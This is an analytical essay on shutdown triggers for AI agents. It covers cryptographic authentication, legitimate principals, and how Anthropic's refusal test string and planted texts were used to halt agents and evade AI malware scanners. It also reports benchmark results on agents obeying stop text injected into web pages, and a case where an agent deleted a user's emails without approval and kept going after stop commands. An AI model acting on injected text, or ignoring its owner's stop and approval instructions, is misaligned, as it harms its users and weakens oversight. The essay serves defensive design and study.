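# Designing AI shutdown triggers that only legitimate principals can activate

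## What a shutdown trigger is and who may use it

A shutdown trigger is the event or message that causes an AI system to halt. The systems that matter most here are agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps by opening web pages, running programs and sending messages. Suppose a company has an agent comparing prices across online shops. On one site, the page footer contains an instruction for automated visitors to stop work at once, and the agent stops. Suppose instead that the company's engineer sends a short, digitally signed message to the server that runs the agent. Software on the server checks the signature against the company's key and ends the process. Both triggers stop the agent, but anybody who can edit that web page, or perhaps just post a review on it, could have caused the first halt, while the second required the company's signing key.

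Pressure for a way to stop AI systems while they run has been building for years. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) traces it to the European Union's AI Act, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul the same year. But saboteurs could exploit an off switch that strangers can press, and a switch is of little use if its owner can't reach it in an emergency. The design problem is to ensure that the people entitled to use the switch can do so and that nobody else can.

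The web page works as a trigger because its footer becomes part of the model's context, which is all the text the model reads when producing its next output, including the company's own instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email with a line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox. A content-triggered halt fires because certain text appears in the context, whoever put it there, so it uses the same route as prompt injection. Lee and colleagues ask whether the route attackers use to redirect agents toward harm could also stop a harmful agent.

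### Four parts of a shutdown

Any shutdown has a trigger, a channel that carries it, a verifier that decides whether it counts, and the halt itself.

| Part | Sentence on a web page | Signed message |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Words telling automated visitors to stop | The engineer's stop message |
| Channel | The page, which the agent loads into its context | A network connection to the server |
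| Verifier | Nothing beyond the model's own reading of the words | Software that checks the signature |
| Halt | The model takes no further actions | The server ends the process |

Each of these four parts can fail separately, so proving the signature scheme sound covers only one of them. Lee and colleagues distinguish delivery from compliance, since an agent may never visit the page with the stop text, may cut the text out to save space, or may read it and carry on. Their experiments put the text on the second page of every run, so every agent that had not already refused its task saw it. Their halt rates therefore measure only compliance, and rates on a real website would be lower. A signed message can also fail, either because a broken network connection blocks the channel or because the server ends one process while a second copy of the agent keeps running elsewhere.

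The two cases differ mainly in the verifier. With the web page, the model that is supposed to stop also judges whether the stop signal is valid, and it judges from text, so anyone who supplies more text can shift the judgment. Lee and colleagues tested this by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives from whoever deploys it, that told the agent to ignore halt signals in web pages. With one of their stop texts and the model Grok-4.3, the share of malicious runs that halted on reading the text fell from 71% to 31%. A system prompt can't affect signature-checking software in this way, because the software doesn't read it.

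Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives developers a test string that makes a Claude model refuse. The security writer Nick Frichette pointed out that anyone able to slip the string into the model's context could force a refusal.

### Principals, and what makes one legitimate

A model's principals are those on whose behalf it acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, names three: Anthropic; operators, who build products on the model; and users, who interact with those products. These categories depend on a person's role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt is acting as an operator. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a similar hierarchy. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has an authority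 level, and the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. OpenAI announced a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In the revised version, as summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work.

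For the purposes of shutdown, a legitimate principal is a person or body entitled to stop the system under rules fixed beforehand. Someone who may give the system work does not automatically have this right. The rules should be fixed beforehand so that people don't have to argue about who is in charge during an emergency.

How much a person or organization may shut down also depends on their role. Suppose an airline uses a developer's model as a booking assistant. A passenger may end her own conversation but not another passenger's. The airline may switch off the assistant on its site but may not stop the same model at a hospital. The developer can withdraw the model from every customer. Askell and colleagues include this limit when they write that Claude should not undermine the ability of legitimate principals to shut AI systems down "as allowed given their role".

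Governments are the hardest to fit into this scheme. Askell and colleagues do not list them among Claude's principals. Regulation affects Claude by binding Anthropic, whose official decisions have authority over Claude. A regulator could therefore have the legal right to order a shutdown but no way to send a command that the system would accept.

A website's owner may also have good reason to want an agent gone, despite not being its principal. Lee and colleagues base their case on this situation. If a criminal runs the agent, the criminal will not send the stop command, and the site owner, who has no access to the model or its server, can only put text on the page. That seems a fair argument for stop text as a last resort against hostile agents, but it is a poor argument for building a text trigger into an agent whose operator would gladly stop it on request. Lee and colleagues themselves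 call their texts a stopgap for the lack of an authenticated channel between websites and agents.

### Who sent this, and may they do it?

Authentication establishes who sent a message, and authorisation establishes whether that sender may do what the message asks. A server room door with a badge reader needs both. The reader identifies the badge as Maria's, then checks whether Maria is on the list of people allowed to enter. Identifying her correctly does not help if that list is wrong.

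Two cases in the constitution show that someone can pass authentication without being a legitimate principal. Thieves might copy Claude's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model on their own machines, where they control the system prompt and any verifier they install. Or a group inside Anthropic might bypass the company's official processes for deciding how to train, oversee and correct the model. Its members could well have genuine accounts and keys, so every message they sent would pass authentication. Askell and colleagues hold that in both cases the people giving instructions are not legitimate, and that Claude's commitment to supporting oversight does not extend to them. The regulator without a key has the opposite problem, since it is authorised but cannot authenticate.

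Askell and colleagues want Claude to comply when Anthropic asks it to pause, provided that such requests "genuinely come from Anthropic", and they tell it to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message is from Anthropic. Text alone doesn't prove who sent it, but cryptography can provide that proof in two main ways.

Shared-key authentication relies on one secret that both sides hold. The sender runs the message and the secret through a fixed calculation and attaches the short result, known as a tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares its result with the tag. For example, an engineer and a server store the same long random number, and the server ignores any stop message whose tag does not match. But any machine that can check a tag can also make one, so if a thousand servers share the key, a thief who breaks into any of them can stop the rest.

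Public-key authentication avoids this by using a linked pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them. For example, if the engineer keeps the private key in a safe and puts the public key on every server, a thief who copies the public key would still need the private key from the safe to make signatures.

A valid signature still does not show when somebody sent the message. In a replay, an attacker resends an old valid message to make it take effect again. For example, someone could record Monday's stop command and send it on Friday, and the signature would still match because the message has not changed. Replaying an old "carry on" message could also keep a system running after its principals had decided to stop it. The usual remedy is a nonce, a value used once, which ties an authorisation to a single request. The server issues a number, accepts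 a stop only if the signed message contains that number, and never accepts the number again. The signed message should also name its target, or an attacker could use a stop meant for the test system on the live one.

### Two errors and three risks

An unauthorized party can activate a shutdown trigger, or the trigger can fail when a legitimate principal uses it. Designers of nuclear weapons have long faced the same problem, because a weapon must always work when its use is ordered and never go off otherwise.

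A wrongful halt can do damage when it interrupts an agent partway through a task, such as moving a company's database. Askell and colleagues describe stopping as a "null action" that is rarely harmful, which is part of their reason for wanting Claude to comply with a genuine request to pause. This is plausible for a chatbot but less so for an agent in the middle of a task. They acknowledge, in a passage on when Claude should raise concerns, that an action left incomplete can do more harm than one finished or never begun. The halt may also be the attacker's goal, if the agent was watching for intruders.

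Three risks follow from these errors, or sit beside them, and they are the standard for judging every design.

- Spoofing is making a system accept a stop or a permission from someone not entitled to give it. A forged stop halts a system that should run. A forged permission keeps one running that should have halted, so spoofing can lead to either error.
- Lockout is the loss of the system by its rightful users, or the loss by its rightful principals of the means to stop or restart it. A forgotten key is enough. So is a forged stop, if nobody can undo it.
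- Abuse is improper use of a trigger by someone who holds valid authority over it, such as a manager at the developer who halts a customer's agents to win a contract dispute.

Abuse is the difficult case because the verifier worked correctly. The key was real and the manager's role allowed a stop. Stronger cryptography does not prevent this, so the limits have to come from rules about who holds keys, how many people must agree, and who examines the record afterwards.

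A shutdown trigger can fail by letting an attacker stop the system or by blocking a rightful stop, and reducing one error often raises the other. Suppose one engineer holds the only stop key, with a 5% chance that an attacker has obtained it and a 5% chance that the engineer is unreachable when the company needs a stop. The company then gives a second engineer a key and requires both signatures, a rule known as a quorum. If the risks for each engineer are independent, the chance that an attacker has both keys is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But a rightful stop now fails if either engineer is unreachable, which has a chance of 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or 9.75%. If either engineer can act alone, the two figures are reversed. Adding a third key holder and requiring any two signatures lowers both chances to about 0.7%. That result depends heavily on independence, which is lost if all three work on the same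 hacked office network.

Text triggers face a related trade-off between halting agents that should stop and sparing those that should continue. Lee and colleagues measured it with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, trying four stop texts on malicious runs and on 250 ordinary web tasks. Without a stop text, the agents completed 78.66% of the ordinary tasks. A flat order to stop halted 52.9% of the malicious runs and cut success on ordinary tasks to 0.8%. The gentlest text left ordinary success at 48.39% but halted only 6.12% of the malicious runs. The best compromise was a text that a search algorithm had selected for leading the model to conclude that its task was illegitimate. It halted 49.96% of malicious runs and left ordinary success at 22%. Because of cost, each figure for malicious runs comes from a single pass through the tests, so the decimals are not reliable, but the fall in ordinary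 success from 79% to under 1% is unlikely to be chance. Lee and colleagues could adjust only the wording, which was the same for every agent that opened the page, whereas a company with keys can change how many it issues and how many must agree.

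## Triggers that fire on text, and who ended up using them

The best-documented halt triggered by text is Anthropic's test string, which began as a tool for testing software. It was in the company's developer documentation by September 2025. Six months later, a Wikipedia editor was using it to stop someone else's agent.

### What the test string was for

Many applications stream a model's answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. Anthropic runs separate programs, called classifiers, that look for text that breaks its policies. Starting with the Claude 4 models, a classifier can cut off a streamed answer partway through. The application then receives the text written so far and a code that gives the reason for stopping as a refusal. It receives no message to show the user, who might see half a sentence and then nothing. Anthropic left it to developers to write that message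 and tidy up the conversation afterwards.

Developers needed to check that their software could handle refusals, but real refusals are awkward to produce on demand. Without the string, a tester would have had to write something that broke Anthropic's policies and hope that a classifier caught it. The string caused a refusal every time. Antivirus companies have long had something similar called the EICAR file, which is harmless but which scanners flag by design so that people can test them.

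Anthropic suggested that developers enter the string as their prompt, but it worked from anywhere in the context. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists ways the string could reach a model, including web forms, support tickets, error logs and shared chats. A helpdesk assistant that opened a ticket containing the string would stop just as if its own developer had typed it. Frichette calls this an integration risk rather than a vulnerability in Claude, because the problem arises when developers pass on untrusted text without safeguards. That seems generous to Anthropic, since its service accepted the string wherever it appeared.

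The refusal also lasted beyond the message that triggered it. A language model does not remember earlier calls, so a chat application typically resends the whole conversation each time the user writes something. Once a customer's message contains the string, every later call includes it and is refused, even if the new question is harmless, until someone deletes that message or starts a new conversation. Anthropic warned developers about this and told them to reset the context after any refusal. Frichette notes that if an application stores its history and reloads it, a single entry containing the string can keep it out of service until a person steps in.

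An outage like this is easy to miss. Anthropic warns in its November 2026 documentation that a refusal returns the same success code as an ordinary answer, so monitoring that counts only errors will not detect it. When a developer submits requests as a batch, the results list refused requests as successful.

By May 2026 the string had stopped working. Frichette, who now labels the technique deprecated, reports that Anthropic patched it. The May version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation keeps the advice about resetting the context but omits the string, and the November version has no replacement. The patch also disabled the string for developers who had used it as intended.

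### Site owners and a Wikipedia editor

Some of those other people ran websites. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger Aphyr described adding the string to every page of a personal blog to reduce spam written by language models. When someone asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat stopped with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to work, because Claude often reads a stored copy of a page instead of fetching a new one.

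A site owner can reasonably turn AI models away, but the string also ended the whole conversation in which Claude read the page. If someone had spent an hour with Claude on a tax question and then asked about one of Aphyr's posts, that conversation would have ended too. Aphyr's text could stop the model even though Aphyr, unlike the user, was not one of its principals.

The Wikipedia case is better known, and accounts of it conflict. TomWikiAssist was an agent built on Claude that wrote and edited articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March 2026, and the agent confirmed that it was an AI. An editor then posted Anthropic's string on the account's public talk page, where Wikipedia editors leave each other messages.

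*The Refusal String Attack* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, reports that a session ended every time the agent's scheduled software fetched the talk page. The comment beside the string read "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch." The sessions left no error message, and the first clue was usage policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. Removing its Wikipedia task did not help because earlier runs had left the string in the agent's stored context, which the operator also had to clear. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then added code that replaces the string with harmless text before the model reads it.

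Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reported instead that the killswitch didn't work. The agent's blog supports this version too. Three days after the post about dead sessions, TomWikiAssist wrote in *The Interrogation* (2026) that an editor had posted the string twice without affecting the agent's responses.

The Wikipedian's account reconciles the two. The first use of the string silenced the agent, and the second, some days later, failed. The editor behind the second attempt found evidence in the public history of the agent's code that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. This is probably what happened, since it fits the dates of both blog posts and explains the agent's immunity, which came from the operator's code removing the string rather than from Claude learning to resist it.

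The twelve-hour figure is less certain because its only source is the blog. A language model wrote the blog, and Gizmodo reports that the operator, Bryan Jacobs, said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its time on Wikipedia.

Wikipedia also had a conventional way to deal with the account. An administrator blocked it from editing, and when it kept posting to its talk page, administrators removed that access too. Both measures worked. Wikipedia's software lets only administrators impose a block, and a change to the agent's code could not undo one. A block also stays within Wikipedia's authority, because it stops the account from editing but leaves the agent free to do other work. The string killed whole sessions, even after the operator had taken Wikipedia off the agent's list of tasks. For a site that can block accounts, the string did little more than disrupt the agent's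 work elsewhere.

### Text that stops the inspector

Companies increasingly use language models to inspect things like contracts, source code and customers' accounts. The people under inspection often write what the model reads, so they can add text that stops it. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik gives the example of a company that submits a design document for automated assessment, where a model decides which checks to run. If the document's footer contains the string, the model stops before ordering any checks. The record of the run can look like a normal completion, so an unassessed document may pass for one with no problems. Frichette describes a customer of a shared service who plants the string in their own sessions to disable the software that enforces the service's rules. Both describe what the string made possible, but neither documents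 a suppressed audit.

Malware authors have tried it without Anthropic's string. Hades is a variant of Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware that infects the public libraries from which programmers download ready-made code. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that researchers at the security company Socket found a malicious file that opened with text about biological and nuclear weapons, addressed to any language model reading it. A computer running the file skips this text. The researchers think it was probably meant to make an AI scanner refuse the file before reaching the harmful code.

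In an older version of this trick, the text planted for the scanner describes the file as safe. The Hades text works if the scanner stops without returning a verdict and the surrounding software then treats the file as clean.

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (2026), David Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, tested how often scanners refuse to analyze malware. Cohen gave several models a sample from the same wave of Shai-Hulud through chat windows, APIs, a coding agent and a local copy. Claude refused in every setting. Google's Gemini refused through its API but caught the malware in its chat window. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen all read the whole file and identified both the malware and the planted text.

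Cohen watched some of the blocked answers form and saw the model begin to point out the suspicious code. Then a guardrail, a safety layer outside the model that checks what goes in and out, replaced the partial answer with a refusal. The refusals did not come from weaker models. The results cover one file on particular settings, and Cohen expects them to shift as companies adjust their guardrails, but they show that a more cautious service can be easier for an outsider to stop.

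Other groups have adopted the idea. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a decoy request about nuclear weapons. Cisco's security researchers have collected 84 malware samples, from January 2025 to July 2026, that contain text written to influence AI analysis. Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026) reports that the best of these techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

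A 35% success rate is useful to a malware author, who can add the text with almost no effort and loses little when it fails, but a company that needs to stop its own agent could not accept a switch that works about one time in three. The test string was far more reliable while it lasted, but it worked just as well for strangers.

Ordinary detection still works against Hades. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, cites an analysis that calls the text a practical trick against naive systems that put a language model first. Scanners that match known code patterns or monitor a program's behavior don't read the planted text as language, so it can't trigger a refusal.

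### Why anyone could use these triggers

Developers, Aphyr and the Wikipedia editor all supplied the same characters and got the same halt. The trigger checked only the text, not who wrote it, so it made no difference that a developer had the right to stop her own application and the Wikipedia editor had no such right.

Attackers could set off Cohen's guardrail even though it was a program separate from the model. Moving the decision out of the model therefore does not prevent spoofing if the new verifier also checks only the text.

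Text is also easy to copy, so anyone who sees a working trigger can reuse it. Fetterman traces a comment in FRUITSHELL, the earliest malware in the collection, that told AI models the file was a harmless program for generating prime numbers. Over the next 15 months the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four separate actors. The test string spread even more easily because Anthropic had published it. When a reader complained that *Blocking Claude* would spoil the trick by publicising it, Aphyr suggested asking Anthropic to remove the string from its documentation. Williams and colleagues proposed in 2025 using secret passwords as triggers.

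Another reader of Aphyr's post predicted that Anthropic would keep accepting the string in a developer's request but ignore it in the material the model reads. That rule would at least partly depend on who sent the string, because making a request requires an account with Anthropic. But it would be hard to enforce, because developers routinely paste customers' emails and web pages into their requests, and the service may then be unable to tell which words are the developer's.

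### Published defences and what they cost

TomWikiAssist's operator chose the most direct defence: deleting the string before it reaches the model. Frichette and Olejnik both recommend this. It is easy and works well against a fixed string, since a simple search will find it. Software that fetches web pages can remove the string before passing the pages on, and it can run in a separate process so that the rest of the agent keeps running if it crashes.

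The filter, like the trigger, acts on the string regardless of who wrote it. Suppose a company had told its safety staff that they could stop its agents by pasting the string into a shared document. An engineer who installed the filter to reduce spoofing by vandals would also lock out the safety staff, perhaps without knowing that they relied on the string. The staff might find out only when they tried to stop an agent and it kept running.

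People can also install the filter without thinking about it. TomWikiAssist's blog describes submitting it to NanoClaw, the software the agent runs on, as a feature that is on by default. One reader of *Blocking Claude* had worried that somebody would release such a tool. Filters like this weaken the case for stop text as a last resort against hostile agents, because a criminal can filter out a well-known string as easily as an honest operator can.

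Filtering is much less useful against text with no fixed wording, like that in Hades. An attacker can raise a forbidden subject in many ways, and a filter broad enough to catch them all would also remove legitimate material. Fetterman is more optimistic about detection, because text meant for a language model has to appear in plain language where a defender can find it. This reasoning holds for malware, where a sentence addressed to an AI is suspicious in itself. Fetterman and Cohen both want scanners to treat such a sentence as evidence that the file is malicious.

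Cohen also advises developers to mark off the file clearly and tell the model that everything inside the marks is material to examine. This should help when planted text contains orders for the model, but it probably does less against text designed to cause a refusal. Cohen says the guardrail evaluates the entire input at once, so forbidden text inside the marks could still trigger it.

The more dependable advice is to change what happens after a halt. Olejnik would record the result as "assessment incomplete" and try again by another route, and would keep documents separate so that one refusal cannot halt a whole batch. The security company Zscaler recommends that a scanner's refusal escalate a file and never clear it. Cohen would send such a file to conventional analysis, to an isolated machine where it can run safely, or to a person. These measures don't prevent the halt, but they do mean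 that an attacker who causes one draws more attention to the file.

Attackers can still cause delay. ESET points out that they could deliberately push AI systems towards steps that need human review. If a scanner sends every refused file to a team of three analysts, someone who uploads a thousand such files stops the team's other work. The defence is still worth having, but the company has to assign enough analysts to handle the queue or limit how many files one sender can submit.

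Anthropic's November 2026 documentation instead advises developers to retry refused requests automatically on another Claude model. This is sensible for a shop's chatbot, because customers get an answer and a false alarm does little harm. But anyone who had planned to halt an agent by making its model refuse could find that the software had passed the task to the next model.

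## Leaving the model to judge whether a stop request is legitimate

A filter that deletes stop text would remove a safety officer's message along with a vandal's, but a language model can try to tell them apart. It might detect that an order to stop appears in the footer of a shop's website and has nothing to do with the model's owner, or that the order makes no sense for the current task. Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to make such judgments, and both have published the rules they train their models to follow.

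### The written rules

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an instruction's authority depends on the role of the message that contains it. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, and tool messages from programs the model calls, such as a web browser. The application assigns these roles, so the author of a web page can't give its text a higher one. Tool messages, attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, and OpenAI adds that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one, so a user can cancel a task she set earlier by typing "stop".

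In the easy cases, an agent should stop for its developer and normally for its user, and it should ignore a stop request in a footer. It is harder to judge a message that mixes words from different people. If a user pastes an article into her message without quotation marks, an order hidden in the article appears to come from her. OpenAI asks the model to guess where the pasted part begins and treat that part as a quotation.

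Users also delegate authority deliberately. A programmer who asks an agent to add a feature expects it to follow the instructions in the project's files, but an instruction to stop in one of those files could be a colleague's warning or an intruder's prank. OpenAI advises ignoring instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, following those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and asking about any that could have serious side effects. A stop order will often look low-risk, so a model applying this test might well obey the intruder.

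According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the October 2026 revision adds a section on human oversight but leaves the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking of instructions, fundamentally unchanged. In 2025 OpenAI forbade its models to make evading shutdown a goal and told them to ensure that any agents they delegated work to respected stop requests. Now, as Mowshowitz describes it, a model must actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down.

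Another change may matter more to anyone who stops an agent in the middle of a job. The 2025 version included advice for models to prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for instance by backing up their work before a step they couldn't undo. A backup makes halting an agent much less disruptive. The advice was in a section on side effects that no user could override, but OpenAI has since demoted that section, so a user can now explicitly set it aside.

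Written rules also describe how a developer hopes its models will behave. OpenAI concedes that its models in everyday use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a caveat that Cornelißen (2026) includes in a summary for companies, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*.

Anthropic's constitution treats stray instructions in much the same way. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email. Unlike OpenAI's rule on untrusted text, the constitution also says that Claude should look harder at requests to unlock a behaviour than at requests to be more careful. Claude should therefore need a good deal of proof before accepting a message's claim that Anthropic has lifted a restriction, but less before following a request for extra caution.

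It is unclear how this applies to a shutdown. A request to pause is about as cautious as a request can be, which suggests it needs little verification. Yet the constitution's commitment to pausing covers only requests that really come from Anthropic, which suggests Claude should check the source. Probably, Claude should obey a genuine pause request even when it disagrees, and may go along with an unverified one if stopping looks sensible anyway. That leaves a lot to the model's judgment when somebody may be trying to fool it. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, lists claims of authority and prompt injection among the questions the constitution raises.

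### Should a stop request need less proof?

There is a good argument for requiring less proof for requests that add restrictions than for requests that remove them. A forged message that adds a restriction usually just wastes time, while one that removes a restriction can give a dangerous ability to someone who shouldn't have it. Some requests for caution need no proof at all, because the person in the conversation could have made them herself. For example, if a message in a passenger's chat claims to come from the airline and tells the booking assistant to stop, the assistant needn't check the claim, since it would have stopped for the passenger.

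Comparing expected harms also supports stopping, as long as an unnecessary stop does little harm. Let C be the harm from obeying a false stop request, H the harm from ignoring a genuine one, and p the probability that the request is genuine. Stopping is the better choice when p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (C + H).

Suppose an agent is drafting a sales report. Obeying a false stop request would waste $50 of work, while ignoring a genuine one would send wrong figures to customers, at a cost of $5,000. The agent should stop if the probability that the request is genuine is above 50 / 5,050, or about 1%, so almost any hint that its owner wants it to stop is enough. If the agent is instead halfway through moving a company's database, an interruption might cost $20,000, while ignoring a genuine stop request would still cost $5,000. The threshold is then 20,000 / 25,000, or 80%.

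The person sending the request may know these numbers better than the model does. Attackers can wait until the database is half moved, or pick an agent that guards a network, where the loss from a false stop is whatever they manage to steal. The value of p isn't fixed either. Once people learn that an agent will stop for a request with a 1% chance of being genuine, forging requests becomes worthwhile, and the genuine share falls. Strangers soon started using Anthropic's test string, which required no proof. Repeated stops are also a problem. One false stop costs the sales team $50, but an agent that someone stops twenty times a day never finishes the report.

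The asymmetry seems right when the message comes from someone who already has some standing in the conversation and the task is easy to resume. It seems wrong for text from strangers, and it is dangerous for any agent whose job is to protect something.

When a stop request is doubtful, a model can pause and ask its owner instead of obeying or ignoring it. OpenAI recommended this in 2025 for instructions of unclear origin, at least before any action that could have serious consequences. A false stop request then causes only a short delay, if somebody answers. But people often leave agents to work overnight, and a question at 3 a.m. halts the work until the owner wakes up. An attacker can also send repeated requests to make the model keep asking, and OpenAI warned that asking for confirmation too often teaches users to approve everything without looking.

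### What models do when a page tells them to stop

Models may not behave as the rules require, and the most detailed measurements of their behavior come from Lee and colleagues. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful prompts and 250 ordinary web tasks. The harmful prompts began as 55 requests for things like harassing someone or harvesting personal data from a website. The researchers took 25 of these from an older benchmark, SafeArena, and wrote the other 30. They then reworded each request in ten ways that people use to get around refusals. Without this step, many models would have refused at the planning stage, before they reached the page with the halting text.

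The researchers tested three kinds of agent on each of four models (Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6). One kind read pages as text, another could also see them, and the third had a system prompt telling it to ignore halt signals. They also tested an agent built on a version of Qwen modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests, for a total of thirteen combinations.

Each combination was tested with the same four texts meant to halt the agent. One was a flat order to stop, written to look like a message from the platform running the agent. Another was a legal notice forbidding automated visitors. The gentlest was a string of near-gibberish that a search algorithm had tuned on a different, smaller model to provoke refusals.

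The headline rate leaves out runs in which the agent refused before reaching the text. Suppose that out of 100 runs, the agent refuses at the outset in 40 and halts as soon as it reads the text in 30. The raw halt rate is 30%, but the headline rate is 50%, because only 60 runs reached the text. The first column below gives the headline rate, averaged over the thirteen combinations. The other columns give raw rates for GPT-5.2 alone.

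| Halting text | Mean halt rate, runs that reached the text | Harmful runs halted, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.66% | – |
| Text found by search | 47.1% | 49.96% | 22.00% | 1.13 |
| Order posing as the platform's | 46.3% | 52.90% | 0.80% | 1.47 |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 31.88% | 1.60% | 2.42 |
| Tuned gibberish | 3.7% | 6.12% | 48.39% | 4.95 |

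Halting rates varied widely around the averages. The searched text halted 98% of the runs that reached it when the agent could see pages and ran on Grok-4.3. Averaged over all four texts, GPT-5.2 halted 46.2% of the time and Gemma4 8.9%. A site owner who posts a halting text doesn't know which model will read it, so they can hardly predict whether it will stop a particular visitor.

In an ordinary text-only agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stopped in 97% of the runs in which it encountered a forged stop order made to look like it came from the platform. OpenAI's rules at the time gave text on a web page no authority, so this high halt rate is not a sign that the model behaved well.

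GPT-5.2 also obeyed the stranger's order when the tasks were ordinary, finishing almost none of them. Those tasks contained nothing harmful, which counts against the explanation that the order merely prompted the model to detect harm in the other tasks.

The Qwen variant with its refusals removed supports the same conclusion. It never refused a harmful request on its own, yet the searched text stopped 39% of its runs and the fake platform order stopped 36%. Lee and colleagues explain that removing the refusals targeted how the model answers users, not how it responds to text from its environment, some of which it treated as a developer's message. The legal notice, which could work only if the model deferred to the law, stopped 0.16% of runs.

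Agents whose system prompt told them to ignore halt signals were much harder to stop. The searched text halted 16.4% of their runs on average, and the platform order halted 7.7%. By the developers' rules, those agents were mostly right to carry on because a system prompt outranks a web page, but here that ranking helps the criminal who wrote the system prompt. Training models to follow the chain of command more faithfully should reduce false stops but also make hostile agents harder for outsiders to stop.

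### What a halt costs everyone else

To compare the texts, the researchers divide the fall in ordinary success by the share of harmful runs halted, and call the result the cost per kill. For the searched text this is (78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96, or 1.13, meaning that success on ordinary tasks falls 1.13 points for each percentage point of harmful runs halted. The figure is 1.47 for the flat order and 2.42 for the legal notice. The gibberish does worst, at 4.95. It leaves the most ordinary agents working, mainly because it hardly stops anything, but it still lowers ordinary success by 30 points.

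The ratio of 1.13 extra failures among ordinary agents for every harmful run stopped applies when half the agents are harmful. Suppose instead that 10,000 agents visit a website and 1% of them are harmful. The searched text halts about 50 of those 100, but it causes about 5,600 extra failures among the 9,900 ordinary agents, or roughly 112 for every harmful run it stops. The text might suit a page that few ordinary agents visit, and Lee and colleagues suggest keeping such texts to places where harm concentrates, such as payment pages or bulk downloads of data. On a shop's front page, it would mostly stop customers' assistants. The researchers describe the flat order and the legal notice as closer to a denial-of-service attack than to a kill switch.

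The searched text does better than the others on this measure, probably because it includes an argument about the model's task, while the flat order is only a command. After reading that argument, models continue honest tasks somewhat more often than dishonest ones. This is weak evidence that models can take legitimacy into account, since ordinary agents still failed more than three quarters of their tasks.

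Each test was run only once, so the gap between 47.1% and 46.3% means little. The tests cover only agents that browse the web, and only GPT-5.2 was tested on the ordinary tasks. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. If they resist prompt injection better, they should also halt less often on texts like these, which would help honest owners but make it harder for sites to repel attackers. The researchers measured whether agents stopped but did not try to measure how much harm that prevented.

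Some of the halts may have had nothing to do with the text. Without any halting text, GPT-5.2 completed only 37.8% of the harmful runs, compared with 92.7% for Grok-4.3 and 99.5% for Gemma4. Text-only agents that halted after meeting the searched text cited it in their reasoning in 20% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. The low end of that range makes the halt rates harder to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the text had no effect, because an agent can act on something it doesn't mention.

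### An owner who couldn't stop her own agent

KILLBENCH is about models that stop for the wrong people. An agent failed in the opposite way in February 2026, when it kept going after its user told it to stop. The user, Summer Yue, is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had set up the agent with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer, and asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to."

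The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it began deleting emails when Yue used it on her real one. She sent it stop commands from her phone, but it carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini where it was working. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reprints her X post, in which she wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." Goldman (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, quotes her calling the incident a "rookie mistake".

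Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted Yue's entire inbox, TechBriefly says it deleted more than 200 emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. TechBriefly's figure is the most specific, though all three accounts are based on Yue's own.

She said it started because the real inbox was much larger and the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long history to fit what the model can read. The rule about waiting for approval existed only in that history, so nothing else stopped the agent once the rule was lost.

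The stop commands could have failed for either of two reasons, and she could not have told which from her phone. The model may have read the messages and kept deleting, or the software may have queued them until the model finished what it was doing, so that the model never saw them in time. Better training might fix the first fault but could not fix the second. KILLBENCH would have missed the second fault because it measures only compliance.

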